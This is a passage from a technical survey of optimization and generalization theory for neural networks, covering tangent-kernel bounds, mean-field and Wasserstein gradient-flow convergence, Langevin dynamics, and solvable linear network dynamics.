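A smaller $\theta$ lowers the floor but slows the first part. To reach an error of 0.3 on a noiseless low-degree polynomial of typical size 1, the theorem uses $\theta=0.05$ and $20^{1/(0.05\,\lambda)}$ examples, where $\lambda$ is the smallest relevant eigenvalue. Since no eigenvalue exceeds $\tfrac12$, this is at least $10^{52}$ examples. The required width also grows with the length of the stream, in proportion to $T^{18\theta}$ for long streams. The theorem therefore proves that one-pass SGD can reach any accuracy, but only with unrealistically many examples and an unrealistically wide network.

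Ji and Telgarsky's one-pass theorem for cross-entropy is much stronger. If every example has margin at least $\gamma$ in the tangent features, about $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ fresh examples, up to logarithmic factors, bring the error rate averaged over the networks visited during training below $\varepsilon$. The perceptron has the same guarantee on linearly separable data. The required width is of order $1/\gamma^8$ times logarithmic factors and does not depend on the length of the stream. For $\gamma=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the theorem needs about 10,000 examples, which is realistic, but at least 100 million neurons. The margin condition also excludes wrong labels.

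For deep networks, most bounds on the loss on new data concern full-batch training. *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar, 2024) bounds the gap between test and training loss through stability, meaning how little the trained weights change if one training example changes. For small steps, the expected gap is at most $2.2/n$ times the sum of the training losses over all steps. With tangent features of margin $\gamma$ and $n$ steps, the test loss is of order $e^{O(H)}/(\gamma^2n)$, which does not depend on the width. An earlier bound for deep networks grew like $\sqrt{m/n}$. On the image datasets MNIST and FashionMNIST, the $2.2/n$ bound followed the measured gap closely for networks with two hidden layers, although Taheri and colleagues could not check whether these networks were wide enough for the theorem. *Optimal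 Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) treats deep ReLU networks, which do not satisfy the smoothness assumption in the 2024 paper.

With noisy labels, they prove an excess risk of order $1/\sqrt n$ after $\sqrt n$ steps, provided the width is at least of order $n^{3H+3}$. For two hidden layers ($H=2$) and 1,000 examples, $n^{3H+3}$ is $10^{27}$.

For squared loss, the best possible rate depends on the kernel and the target. Let $c\in[0,1]$ measure how slowly the kernel's eigenvalues fall, and let $s>0$ measure how strongly the target concentrates on the eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues. No method can guarantee an excess risk below order $n^{-2s/(2s+c)}$. Nitanda and Suzuki showed in 2021 that averaged one-pass SGD on a two-layer network achieves this rate for $s$ between $\tfrac12$ and 1, but their proof needs a width exponential in $n$.

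Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, prove the rate for deep networks of polynomial width when $2s+c>1$. They show that the trained network stays close to the predictor that gradient descent learns with the infinite-width kernel, then carry over the known guarantee for the kernel method. With $s=\tfrac12$, $c=1$ and 10,000 examples, the excess risk is of order 0.01, and the theorem for SGD requires a width at least of order $10^{12}$ times the input dimension. Their SGD samples with replacement from stored examples, so it is not streaming. The neurons in the last hidden layer start in pairs that cancel, which makes the output's gradients with respect to all lower layers zero at initialization, so the limiting kernel comes from the last hidden layer alone.

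### What a fixed kernel learns slowly

In these theorems, a network can reach a low loss because it behaves like a linear predictor. Critics reply that this leaves out what makes networks useful. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach showed that laziness comes from the scale of the output, not from width as such. The two-weight network illustrates their point. Its weights start at $(a,b)=(1,0)$, the target is 1, and the output is $sab$ for a fixed scale $s$. Training with infinitely small steps raises $a^2+b^2$ from 1 to 2.24 when $s=1$, but only to 1.0002 when $s=100$, so the network is lazy at the larger scale even with just two weights. In their experiments, convolutional networks for image classification became less accurate when the scale pushed them into the lazy regime.

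Yehudai and Shamir proved in 2019 that, for Gaussian inputs, linear combinations of random features cannot approximate every ReLU neuron unless the number of features or the size of the coefficients is exponential in the input dimension. Their result covers the tangent features of a random network. Du and colleagues cite proofs that gradient descent can learn a single ReLU neuron directly.

Ghorbani, Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari showed in the same year that the number of examples also limits what these methods can learn. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions, a kernel method of this type with fewer than about $d^{k+1}$ examples can fit at most a polynomial of degree $k$. With $d=1{,}000$, learning a cubic target takes close to a billion examples. This is true even if the target depends on only one direction, because the kernel is the same in all directions and the method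 cannot benefit from the simpler structure.

The simplest such target is the XOR problem, where the inputs are $d$ random signs and the label is the product of the first two. A kernel fixed in advance cannot be tailored to this pair rather than the other $d(d-1)/2-1$. Ji and Telgarsky report that *Regularization Matters* (2018) proves that any classifier based on the tangent kernel needs on the order of $d^2$ examples for a noisy version of this problem. The margin $\gamma$ is at least $1/(60d)$, so the number of examples in their one-pass theorem matches this lower bound up to logarithmic factors. But the width the theorem requires contains the factor $1/\gamma^8$, which is about $10^{30}$ for $d=100$ and $\gamma=1/(60d)$.

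### Leaving the kernel regime

Taheri and colleagues show the benefit of letting a network's weights move far. Their network has $m$ neurons with squared activations and outputs $\frac1{2m}\sum_ia_i(w_i\cdot x)^2$, where the signs $a_i$ are fixed. The loss is linear in the output, the step size is $m$, and every step uses a fresh batch. On average, one step doubles the component of $w_i$ along $(1,1)$ in the first two coordinates if $a_i=1$, or along $(1,-1)$ if $a_i=-1$, and leaves the other coordinates unchanged. After about $\ln d$ steps the doubled components dominate, and the network computes a multiple of $(x_1+x_2)^2-(x_1-x_2)^2=4x_1x_2$.

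The theorem uses batches of $d\ln^{14}d$ examples. This grows more slowly than $d^2$, but is smaller only once $d$ exceeds about $10^{24}$. In the simulations, however, 20 neurons and batches of $6d$ examples were enough.

Other work extends the kernel picture. Bai and Lee (2019) keep the quadratic term in the expansion around the starting weights, which lowers the number of examples needed to learn XOR to order $d$. For three-layer residual networks, Allen-Zhu and Li found a class of targets that SGD learns with much lower test error than any kernel method given the same number of examples. *Learning Over-Parametrized Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks beyond NTK* (2020) proves a similar separation for Gaussian inputs and a particular family of two-layer targets. For deep networks, Taheri and colleagues prove a theorem that allows the weights to move a distance that grows with the width, where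 earlier proofs allowed only a constant distance. With $H$ hidden layers, this distance grows only as the width to the power $1/(6H+4)$, so doubling it in a network with two hidden layers takes 65,536 times as many neurons.

*Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) replaces the fixed kernel with one that depends on the data and the path of training. The theorems for deep networks still use a fixed kernel. Zhou and colleagues note that their 2026 result holds only while the network stays close to its linear approximation, and list guarantees for networks with substantial feature learning as an open problem.

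## Convexity over distributions of neurons

The theorems for wide networks near their initial weights get their convexity from a linear approximation, which holds only while every neuron barely moves. A two-layer network can also be described by the distribution of its neurons instead of a list of weights. This change of variable makes the loss exactly convex, however far the neurons move.

A neuron with weights $\theta=(a,w)$ outputs $a\,\sigma(w\cdot x)$, where $\sigma$ is the activation. A network that averages $m$ neurons computes

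$$f_\mu(x)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x)=\int a\,\sigma(w\cdot x)\,d\mu(a,w),$$

where the distribution $\mu$ places a mass of $1/m$ on each neuron. A continuous $\mu$ describes an infinitely wide network, called the mean-field limit. The integral is linear in $\mu$. Squared loss and cross-entropy are convex in the output, so the population risk $R(\mu)$ is convex in $\mu$, for the same reason that the risk of a linear predictor is convex in its weights.

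The tangent-kernel theorems divide the sum over neurons by $\sqrt m$, which allows the output to change while each neuron hardly moves. With the factor $1/m$ used here, the output changes by 1 only if the neurons' own outputs change by 1 on average. The hidden weights therefore move substantially, and the network learns features.

Averaging two distributions of neurons is different from averaging two weight vectors. For example, two ReLU neurons with $a=2$, one with $w=1$ and the other with $w=-1$, have the average output $\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)=|x|$. Swapping the neurons gives another weight vector for the same function. The mean of the two weight vectors has $w=0$ in both neurons, so its output is zero everywhere. The mean of the two distributions is the same distribution, with half the neurons at $1$ and half at $-1$, so it still computes $|x|$.

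The average of two distributions is a network that contains the neurons of both, and its output is the average of their outputs. The two-weight network with output $ab$ and target 1 had perfect fits at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ but a loss of $\tfrac12$ halfway between them. A network with one neuron at each of these points, whose outputs are averaged, has zero loss.

### Neurons move and cannot jump

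Moving along such a mixture means removing neurons from one place and adding them in another without moving them through the space between, which gradient descent cannot do. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, compare the neurons to the particles of a gas. If the neurons occupy two separate regions, the share in each region stays constant until some of them cross the gap.

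The movement follows from the first variation of the risk,

$$V_\mu(\theta)=\mathbb E\big[\ell'(f_\mu(x),y)\;a\,\sigma(w\cdot x)\big],$$

which is the rate at which the risk changes as we add a little mass at $\theta$. Here $\ell'$ is the derivative of the loss in the output. Each neuron moves with velocity $-\nabla V_\mu(\theta)$, once we multiply the step size by $m$ to cancel the factor $1/m$ in the gradient. The neurons interact only through $\mu$.

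The resulting path of $\mu$ is a Wasserstein gradient flow. The Wasserstein distance $W(\mu,\nu)$ is the smallest root-mean-square distance that neurons can travel to turn $\mu$ into $\nu$, over all assignments of starting points to end points. Over a short time $\tau$, the flow moves $\mu$ approximately to the $\nu$ that minimises $R(\nu)+W(\mu,\nu)^2/(2\tau)$.

In this geometry, the midpoint between two distributions is reached by moving each neuron half of the way from its starting position to its final one. If every neuron moves from $(1,1)$ to $(-1,-1)$, the midpoint has every neuron at the origin and a loss of $\tfrac12$. The risk is convex along mixtures but not along this path, so the proof that tracks the distance to the best predictor still fails.

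A distribution can therefore be stationary without being optimal. It is stationary if $V_\mu$ has zero slope at every neuron, and optimal if $V_\mu$ is nowhere lower than at the neurons. In the two-weight example with all neurons at the origin, $V_\mu=-ab$ has zero slope at the origin, so the distribution is stationary. It is not optimal, because $V_\mu$ is negative at $(1,1)$, but there is no neuron there to move down the slope.

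Mei and colleagues produced such a failure with one-pass SGD. They trained 800 neurons on 320 features to separate two Gaussian classes that had the same centre but standard deviations of 1.5 and 0.5. The activation function first fell and then rose, and the neurons had no output weights. SGD converged to different limits from starting weights of length about 0.1 and about 0.4, one with low risk and one with high risk. The equation for the infinite-width limit predicted both outcomes.

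### When the flow can only end at a global minimum

Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, found conditions that exclude bad limits. The two-weight example shows the mechanism. With many neurons, the output is $f$, the mean of $a_jb_j$, and every neuron follows

$$\dot a=(1-f)\,b,\qquad \dot b=(1-f)\,a .$$

So $a+b$ grows at the rate $1-f$ and $a-b$ shrinks at the same rate. Suppose $f$ settled at a value below 1. Every neuron with $a+b\ne0$ would then grow exponentially, and $f$ could not stay where it was. If $f$ settled above 1, $a-b$ would grow instead. The only possible limit is $f=1$, as long as some neurons start off the line $b=-a$ and some off the line $b=a$. (Linear networks like this one also conserve certain averages over the neurons, such as the mean of $a^2-b^2$, which Peyré (2026), in *Mean field conservation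 laws*, uses to control the speed of training.)

The general theorem needs more, because with nonlinear neurons the useful direction can be anywhere. Its premises are as follows.

The theorem assumes a smooth convex loss, such as squared loss or binary cross-entropy, and covers both the population risk and the training loss. It also assumes exact gradients, with no sampling noise, and infinitely small steps.

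*Infinite width.* As $m$ grows, the paths of $m$ neurons converge to the Wasserstein gradient flow. The next premise requires that there be no gaps between neurons, which is impossible with a finite number of them.

The neurons start spread out. For sigmoid neurons, the output weights all start at zero and the hidden weights cover the whole space. For ReLU neurons, the hidden weights cover a sphere around the origin, with output weights of both signs. The flow moves neurons continuously, so it cannot open a gap in this coverage in finite time.

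*Homogeneity.* Scaling some or all of a neuron's weights must scale its output by a fixed power. A sigmoid neuron's output is proportional to $a$, and a ReLU neuron's output quadruples when $a$ and $w$ both double. In either case $V_\mu$ is proportional to $a$, and hence

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\frac{a^2}2=-a\,\frac{\partial V_\mu}{\partial a}=-V_\mu(\theta).$$

A neuron at a point where $V_\mu$ is negative therefore keeps growing as long as it stays in such a region.

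The theorem assumes that the distribution converges in Wasserstein distance to some limit $\mu$, which keeps the mean squared weight bounded. The proof supposes that $\mu$ is not optimal and derives a contradiction. Since $V_\mu=a\,\partial V_\mu/\partial a$ and the derivative is zero at a stationary point, $V_\mu$ is zero at every neuron of $\mu$. By convexity along mixtures, $R(\nu)\ge R(\mu)+\int V_\mu\,d(\nu-\mu)$ for every $\nu$, so any better distribution must have mass where $V_\mu<0$. Because the initial distribution was spread out, some fraction $q$ of the neurons is in that region, and Chizat and Bach use homogeneity to show that they remain there. If $V_\mu\le-c$ on the region, the mean of $a^2$ grows by at least $2cq$ per unit of time, so it is unbounded and the flow cannot have converged.

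So if the flow converges, its limit is a global minimum over all distributions, and the loss of a finite network approaches that minimum as width and training time go to infinity, in either order. The theorem gives no rate, so it does not bound the number of neurons or the training time needed for a given accuracy.

The result assumes that the flow converges, which Chizat and Bach expect but could not prove under interesting assumptions. It also requires differentiability, and the kink of the ReLU prevents them from defining the flow in the usual parameterisation. Their ReLU result therefore replaces each weight $\theta_i$ by $\theta_i|\theta_i|$ and fixes the output signs at random, which represents the same functions with a differentiable formula. A further technical condition excludes certain pathological functions.

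In their simulations, modest widths were enough. With two-dimensional inputs and a target made of four ReLU neurons, minibatch SGD failed with 5 neurons but succeeded with 10 and with 100. This agrees with Safran and Shamir's finding that a few extra neurons remove most bad local minima. Training only the output weights of a fixed grid of neurons required far more neurons on several synthetic problems.

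### Smooth activations, several classes and attention

GELU, softplus and most other smooth activations are not homogeneous. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (Petit, Poon and Peyré, 2026) extends the theorem to such activations, for squared loss and for cross-entropy with two or more classes. The key step is to find a region of weight space that neurons never leave and in which they keep growing, and the paper constructs such regions in three ways.

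One construction covers bounded activations such as sigmoid and tanh in networks with a single output. It also repairs Chizat and Bach's proof for this case, but needs an extra condition. Another construction covers GELU, softplus and similar functions, which behave like a ReLU when a neuron's weights are very large. It requires the inputs to have a probability density, which a stream of measurements may have but a finite dataset never does.

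The last construction works for discrete data and several outputs. It also applies to a single attention layer, the component of a transformer that mixes information between positions, with the number of attention heads taking the place of width. It requires a certain function of the weights to have a non-degenerate local maximum at every non-optimal distribution, and nobody knows how to check this for a given task.

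The starting distribution may now be an ordinary Gaussian, but Petit and colleagues still have to assume that the flow converges. With cross-entropy, this assumption fails if the network can separate the classes perfectly. No distribution then attains the lowest risk, just as no finite weights did for a linear predictor, so the flow has no limit and the theorem does not apply.

### Noise gives a rate

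Noisy gradient descent adds independent Gaussian noise with variance $2\eta\tau$ to every weight at each step of size $\eta$. The number $\tau$ is the temperature. A penalty on large weights keeps the neurons from drifting away. In the limit of many neurons and small steps, this procedure is called mean-field Langevin dynamics, and it minimises

$$F(\mu)=G(\mu)+\tau\int\ln\mu\;d\mu ,$$

where $G$ is the risk plus the penalty. The second term is lower for more spread-out distributions. Mei and colleagues proved that the dynamics converge to the only minimum of $F$. Chizat (2022), in *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, and Nitanda, Wu and Suzuki (2022), in *Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics*, independently found the rate.

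Their proof is short. Let $V_\mu$ now include the penalty, and let $\nu$ be the distribution with density proportional to $e^{-V_\mu/\tau}$. The neurons would settle into $\nu$ if $V_\mu$ stopped changing. Write $\mathrm{KL}(\mu|\nu)$ for the relative entropy, the average of $\ln(\mu/\nu)$ under $\mu$, and $I(\mu|\nu)$ for the average squared length of the gradient of $\ln(\mu/\nu)$. Three facts then combine:

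$$\frac{dF}{dt}=-\tau^2I(\mu|\nu),\qquad I(\mu|\nu)\ge2\rho\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu|\nu),\qquad \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu|\nu)\ge F(\mu)-F^* .$$

The first is the energy that the flow dissipates. The second is the log-Sobolev inequality, which holds for some $\rho>0$ if the neurons' outputs are bounded and smooth and the penalty is quadratic. The third follows from convexity of $G$ along mixtures. Together they give

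$$F(\mu_t)-F^*\le e^{-2\rho\tau t}\,\big(F(\mu_0)-F^*\big),$$

which is the PL argument again, with distributions in place of weights. Convexity along mixtures bounds the gap, and the noise guarantees a slope wherever the gap is positive, since it leaves no region of weight space empty.

The log-Sobolev constant $\rho$ can be very small at low temperatures. For squared loss and binary cross-entropy with a penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$, Nitanda and colleagues obtain a value of $\rho$ that makes the rate $2\rho\tau$ equal to $4\lambda e^{-c/\tau}$, where $c$ depends on the bounds on the loss and the activation. With $c=1$, halving the temperature $\tau$ from 0.1 to 0.05 makes the guaranteed convergence 22,000 times slower.

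A high temperature doesn't solve the problem, because the minimum of $F$ is not the minimum of the risk. With $p$ weights per neuron, Mei and colleagues bound the difference by a constant times $p\tau$, so guaranteeing a fixed accuracy requires a temperature $\tau$ of order $1/p$. They expect training time to grow exponentially with $p$ in general, although some problems take only constant time.

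Lowering the temperature during training removes the bias in principle. Chizat proves that with $\tau_t=\alpha/\ln t$ and $\alpha$ large enough, $G$ itself, without the entropy term, converges to its minimum. If $\alpha=1$ were enough, the temperature would reach 0.1 at time 22,000 and 0.05 only at time 485 million.

Without noise, convergence rates have been proved in narrower cases. Petit and colleagues cite a proof by Chen, Vanden-Eijnden and Bruna that the squared training loss of a wide network with fixed output weights falls geometrically if the training inputs are linearly independent. Chatterjee's theorem also requires this condition.

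The mean-field limit can learn from fewer examples than a fixed kernel. In *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, Shang, Wakayama and colleagues (2026) study Gaussian inputs with $d$ features and a target that depends on only one direction, through a function that matches the network's activation. At low temperature, the neurons gather around that direction, even though the entropy term penalises concentration. The excess risk after training on $n$ stored examples is then of order $d/n$ up to logarithms, or $Md/n$ if the target depends on $M$ directions. With $d=1{,}000$ and one direction, reaching an excess risk of 0.01 takes on the order of 100,000 examples. These rates describe the distribution that full-batch training reaches in the long run, and the general bound on training time is worst at low temperature.

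### Finite width and a single pass

Everything so far concerns infinitely many neurons and exact gradients. Mei and colleagues connect the limit to streaming SGD. They assume squared loss, bounded labels and bounded neuron outputs. Run SGD with $m$ neurons and step size $\eta$ for $T/\eta$ examples, and compare its population risk with the risk of the infinite-width flow at the same moment. With probability at least $1-e^{-z^2}$, the two differ throughout the run by at most

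$$C\,e^{CT}\sqrt{\max(1/m,\,\eta)}\;\Big(\sqrt{p+\ln(m/\eta)}+z\Big),$$

where $C$ depends only on the bounds in the assumptions.

The bound depends only mildly on width and step size, but it grows exponentially with time. With $p=100$, a million neurons, $\eta=10^{-6}$, $z=2$ and an assumed $C=1$, it is 0.036 after a million examples ($T=1$) and about 290 after ten million ($T=10$). Mei and colleagues do not expect to improve the exponential factor without further assumptions, since the general setting includes unstable dynamics in which small deviations grow.

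The bound is useful when the limit converges quickly, which Mei and colleagues prove for the two Gaussian classes with a suitable increasing activation. Under squared loss, the best linear predictor does no better than a constant, because the inputs are uncorrelated with the label. If the number of features $d$ is large and the network has at least a constant times $d$ neurons, a number of examples proportional to $d$ is enough for one-pass SGD to come within any chosen distance of the lowest risk such a network can reach. Adding neurons does not raise that number. The constants and their dependence on the accuracy are unknown.

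Noisy one-pass SGD has a general guarantee of the same kind that does not need Gaussian data, but $m$ and $1/\eta$ must be at least of order $e^{CT}p$, where $p$ is the number of weights per neuron. Since $T$ can be exponential in $p$, the required width can be doubly exponential in $p$.

Later work narrows the gap between the two descriptions in special cases. Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), as described by Petit and colleagues, bound the error of finite networks over training times that grow polynomially, for targets that depend on one direction. Huan and Yuan (2026) show that SGD on a many-head attention layer with cross-entropy loss follows its mean-field limit for a finite time.

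### Deep networks

*Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning* (2025) states that global convergence "remains poorly understood" for networks with more layers. The change of variable makes one layer linear, but the layers still compose. Suppose a residual network has two blocks and one-dimensional inputs, and each block adds half the average output of its neurons to its input. With linear neurons, the blocks multiply the input by $1+s_1/2$ and $1+s_2/2$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the blocks' averages of $ab$. If the target equals the input, $s_1=s_2=0$ and $s_1=s_2=-4$ both fit perfectly. Mixing the two networks' distributions equally in each block gives $s_1=s_2=-2$ and an output of zero, so convexity along mixtures already fails with two blocks.

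It is still possible to control how much a very deep network stretches or shrinks small changes in its input. *Training (very) deep ResNets* (Peyré, 2026) scales each of $L$ blocks by $1/L$, so that for smoothly varying weights the depth acts like time in a differential equation. If the correction a block computes changes by at most $K$ times the change in its input, the whole network stretches a small change in the input by a factor of at most $e^K$ and, for large $L$, shrinks it by at most about the same factor. For $K=1$ these limits are about 2.7 and 0.37, whether the network has a hundred blocks or a million.

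The loss can be hard to minimise even when signals pass safely through the layers. Peyré credits Raphaël Barboni with an example whose loss has no bad local minima but has a saddle that becomes flatter as depth increases. In a simple version, all $L$ blocks share one complex number $z$, the network multiplies its input by $(1+z/L)^L$, and the target factor is 1. The fit is perfect at $z=0$, and the saddle is at $z=-L$, where the output is zero. Halfway between these points, the gradient of the squared error has length 0.016 with 8 blocks and about $3\times10^{-24}$ with 80.

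A convergence theorem for this kind of limit therefore has to assume a good initialization. Petit and colleagues report that Barboni, de Hoop, Furuya and Peyré (2026) proved convergence for transformers in the limit of infinitely many attention heads and infinite depth, when the loss is small at initialization.

In *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026) use noise instead of the infinite limit. They train fully connected networks of fixed depth on the squared training loss, with infinitely small steps, added noise and a weight penalty. The activations are smooth, and those in the last hidden layer are also bounded. In the long run, the probability distribution of the weights is the initial Gaussian reweighted by $e^{-\hat R/\tau}$, where $\hat R$ is the training loss. An argument modelled on the second law of thermodynamics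 shows that the distribution also stays comparable to the initial one at every earlier time. A nearly singular tangent kernel is very unlikely at the start, so it remains unlikely during training, even though the weights may move far. In experiments, the gradients of the outputs did move away from their initial values.

The expected loss then falls exponentially to a floor, at a rate that does not slow down as the noise decreases. But with $n$ examples, the floor is at least of order $n\tau$ and every hidden layer needs at least on the order of $n/\tau$ neurons, even for well-separated data. For 1,000 examples, a floor of 0.01 requires $\tau=10^{-5}$ and a hundred million neurons per layer, ignoring constants and logarithms. The required width grows with the number of stored examples, so the theorem does not extend to an unlimited stream.

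## Following training step by step in solvable networks

In some networks, a few numbers determine the loss throughout training. Researchers can then prove convergence by calculating how one update changes those numbers and solving or bounding the resulting recursion, without relying on general conditions on the loss surface. For networks without nonlinear activations, the numbers are the entries of the product of the weight matrices, together with some quantities that training preserves. For a target that depends on one hidden direction of the input, the only number needed is the cosine of the angle between the learned direction and the hidden one.

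### Two weights and a conserved quantity

Take the two-weight network again, with output $s=ab$ and loss $\tfrac12(s-1)^2$. With infinitely small steps, $\dot a=(1-s)b$ and $\dot b=(1-s)a$, and therefore

$$\dot s=(a^2+b^2)(1-s).$$

If the weights start equal and positive, they stay equal, so $a^2+b^2=2s$ and $\dot s=2s(1-s)$. The output then follows an S-shaped curve. Starting from 0.01, it reaches 0.5 at time $\tfrac12\ln99\approx2.3$ and 0.99 at about 4.6. At time 1.15 the output is still only 0.09 and the loss has fallen from 0.49 to 0.41, so a plot of the loss shows a plateau followed by a fast drop. Each hundredfold reduction of the starting output lengthens the plateau by about 2.3. A linear predictor with one weight has $\dot w=1-w$, so it has no plateau and goes from 0.01 to 0.5 in time 0.7.

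For unequal weights, the equation for $s$ still contains $a^2+b^2$. The missing information is the imbalance $\lambda=a^2-b^2$, which never changes because $a^2$ and $b^2$ both grow at the rate $2s(1-s)$. Since $(a^2+b^2)^2=\lambda^2+4s^2$,

$$\dot s=\sqrt{\lambda^2+4s^2}\;(1-s).$$

The starting weights now matter only through the initial output and $\lambda$, as Peyré (2026) explains in *Intrinsic dynamics of overparameterized dynamics*. The square root is at least $|\lambda|$, so the distance from $s$ to 1 shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-|\lambda|t}$. Training therefore converges from every start with $a^2\ne b^2$, even though the loss is not convex, and only runs with $\lambda=0$ can converge to the saddle at the origin. For example, a run that starts with $b=0$ and $a^2=0.1$ has an initial output of zero and reaches an output of 0.5 at time 1.8.

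Streaming SGD preserves the imbalance only approximately, because a finite step with residual $r$ multiplies it by $1-\eta^2r^2$, as in gradient descent. With noisy targets the residual never settles at zero, so the imbalance slowly decays. For noise of variance 1 and $\eta=0.01$, it halves about every 6,900 examples, while the plateau of length 2.3 lasts only 230 examples. A proof for small steps can therefore treat $\lambda$ as nearly constant while the network fits the target, but not over an unlimited stream.

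### Linear networks with many neurons

The same argument works for matrices. Let $Z=AB^{\mathsf T}$ be the linear map that a two-layer linear network computes, and let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $Z$. Then $\dot A=-GB$ and $\dot B=-G^{\mathsf T}A$. The matrices $A^{\mathsf T}A$ and $B^{\mathsf T}B$ have the same derivative, $-(A^{\mathsf T}GB+B^{\mathsf T}G^{\mathsf T}A)$, so their difference is constant. If the difference is zero, the network is balanced, and $AA^{\mathsf T}$ must be the square root of $ZZ^{\mathsf T}$. The product then follows an equation of its own:

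$$\dot Z=-(ZZ^{\mathsf T})^{1/2}\,G-G\,(Z^{\mathsf T}Z)^{1/2}.$$

Peyré gives a similar equation for when the difference is a multiple of the identity matrix and both factors keep full column rank. For other differences, the product of the factors and a single number may not determine the speed of training.

Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12\|Z-Z^*\|^2$ and $Z$ starts balanced, with the same singular vectors as the target $Z^*$. Each singular value $s_i$ of $Z$ then follows the two-weight equation, $\dot s_i=2s_i(\sigma_i-s_i)$, where $\sigma_i$ is the corresponding singular value of the target. If every $s_i$ starts at 0.001, a direction with $\sigma_i=1$ is half learned at time 3.5 and one with $\sigma_i=0.1$ at time 23. The network therefore learns the target one direction at a time, starting with the largest singular value. *Deep Linear Networks Dynamics* (2021) conjectures that deep linear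 networks generally behave similarly when their starting weights are small. Gradient descent would pass near a sequence of saddles where the product has increasing rank, and end at a global minimum of lowest rank. The paper supports this with a partial proof and experiments.

Zhang and Peyré (2026), in *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training*, prove a rate without assuming balance or aligned singular vectors. Their network averages over its neurons, as in the mean-field limit. With one input and one output, let $p$, $q$ and $s$ be the averages of $a^2$, $b^2$ and $ab$ over the neurons. Both $p-q$ and $pq-s^2$ are conserved, and

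$$\dot s=\sqrt{g^2+4s^2}\;(1-s),\qquad g^2=(p-q)^2+4(pq-s^2).$$

The second part of $g^2$ is positive unless all the neurons have the same ratio of $a$ to $b$. Differences in this ratio therefore keep $g$ positive, as imbalance did for a single neuron. Two neurons that start at $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are each balanced, and the second would converge to the saddle on its own. Together they have $g=2$, so the error shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-2t}$.

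For any number of inputs and outputs, Zhang and Peyré define a corresponding number $g$ from the second moments of the initial weights. It is positive whenever the matrix of these second moments is positive definite. The excess loss at time $t$ is then at most $e^{-2\kappa gt}$ times its starting value. For squared loss, $\kappa$ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of $\mathbb E[xx^{\mathsf T}]$, so the guaranteed rate is $g$ times that of a linear predictor. Independent starting weights of variance $\sigma^2$ give $g=2\sigma^2$ in the limit of many neurons, and a width proportional to the number of inputs plus outputs is enough to keep most of this rate. If the layer connected to the larger of these two groups starts at zero, a width proportional to the size of the smaller group is enough.

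Some such condition is necessary. Suppose there are two inputs and two outputs, every neuron connects only the first input to the first output, and the target connects only the second input to the second output. If the neurons' contributions cancel at the start, every gradient is zero and the weights never change. In this example, $g=0$.

Each update of gradient descent with a finite step slightly changes the conserved quantities, so Zhang and Peyré bound the accumulated change. Their condition on the step size is conservative. In the two-neuron example, it allows a step of about 0.0005, while the minimum that the run approaches is stable for steps up to about 0.7. Their result assumes exact gradients, as does the rate for small steps.

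### Deep linear networks

With $m$ layers of one weight each and equal starting weights, the output follows $\dot s=m\,s^{2-2/m}(1-s)$. The output takes 3.8 units of time to grow from 0.01 to 0.5 with three layers and 2.3 with two. Starting from 0.0001, it takes 21 with three layers and 4.6 with two. A deep linear network can represent only linear functions, so the third layer here makes the plateau much longer without adding to what the network can compute.

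Conservation laws also help to keep the weights bounded. Multiplying one layer by a number and dividing a neighbouring layer by it leaves the output unchanged. As a result, the difference between the two layers' squared lengths stays constant when training takes infinitely small steps, so if one layer grew without limit, the others would have to grow too.

Diederen, Rauhut and Terstiege (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Flow for Learning Convolutional Neural Networks*, prove convergence for linear convolutional networks, in which each layer slides a short filter along its input. The main difficulty is showing that the filters stay bounded. The paper treats the entries of each filter as the coefficients of a polynomial, so stacking two layers multiplies their polynomials. The product of two polynomials of fixed degree cannot be small when both factors are large, whereas two large matrices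 can multiply to zero. Since the filters stay bounded, the Łojasiewicz argument shows that they converge to a single stationary point. The theorem covers squared loss and several others, under a mild condition on the data, but only for infinitely small steps.

The stationary point may be worse than the best linear predictor. For example, two stacked filters of width 2 are equivalent to one filter of width 3 whose polynomial is a product of two real linear factors. No such product equals $1+x^2$, so the network cannot represent the filter $(1,0,1)$.

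### SGD on deep linear networks

For fully connected linear networks, gradient descent with exact gradients and small enough steps converges to a stationary point, and from almost every start that point is essentially a global minimum. *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks* (Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues, October 2026) proves a version for SGD. It adds a penalty $\lambda\big(\tfrac12\|W\|^2\big)^\beta$ to the squared loss, where $W$ stands for all the weights and $\beta$ is at least the number of layers $m$. The step sizes must have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, as with steps proportional to $1/t$. With probability one, the gradient of the penalised loss then goes to zero, the loss converges, and the weights approach the set of stationary points.

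The proof first shows that the weights stay bounded. Far from the origin, the gradient of the squared loss grows like the size of the weights to the power $2m-1$, and the gradient of the penalty grows like the size to the power $2\beta-1$. If $\beta>m$, the penalty eventually dominates and pulls the weights back for every batch. If $\beta=m$, the same holds for a large enough $\lambda$. Next, the proof compares the run with training that uses exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Over any fixed stretch of training time, the two paths get closer as the steps shrink, because the sampling noise averages out. Finally, training with exact gradients lowers the loss wherever the gradient is nonzero, so the weights can only settle where the gradient is zero.

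The theorem gives no convergence rate, and its step sizes are very small. In one three-layer experiment, the formula starts the step size at about 0.00003. Runs with much larger steps that violate the theorem's conditions also stayed bounded. The stationary point may also be a poor one, such as the origin, where SGD stays if all the weights start at zero.

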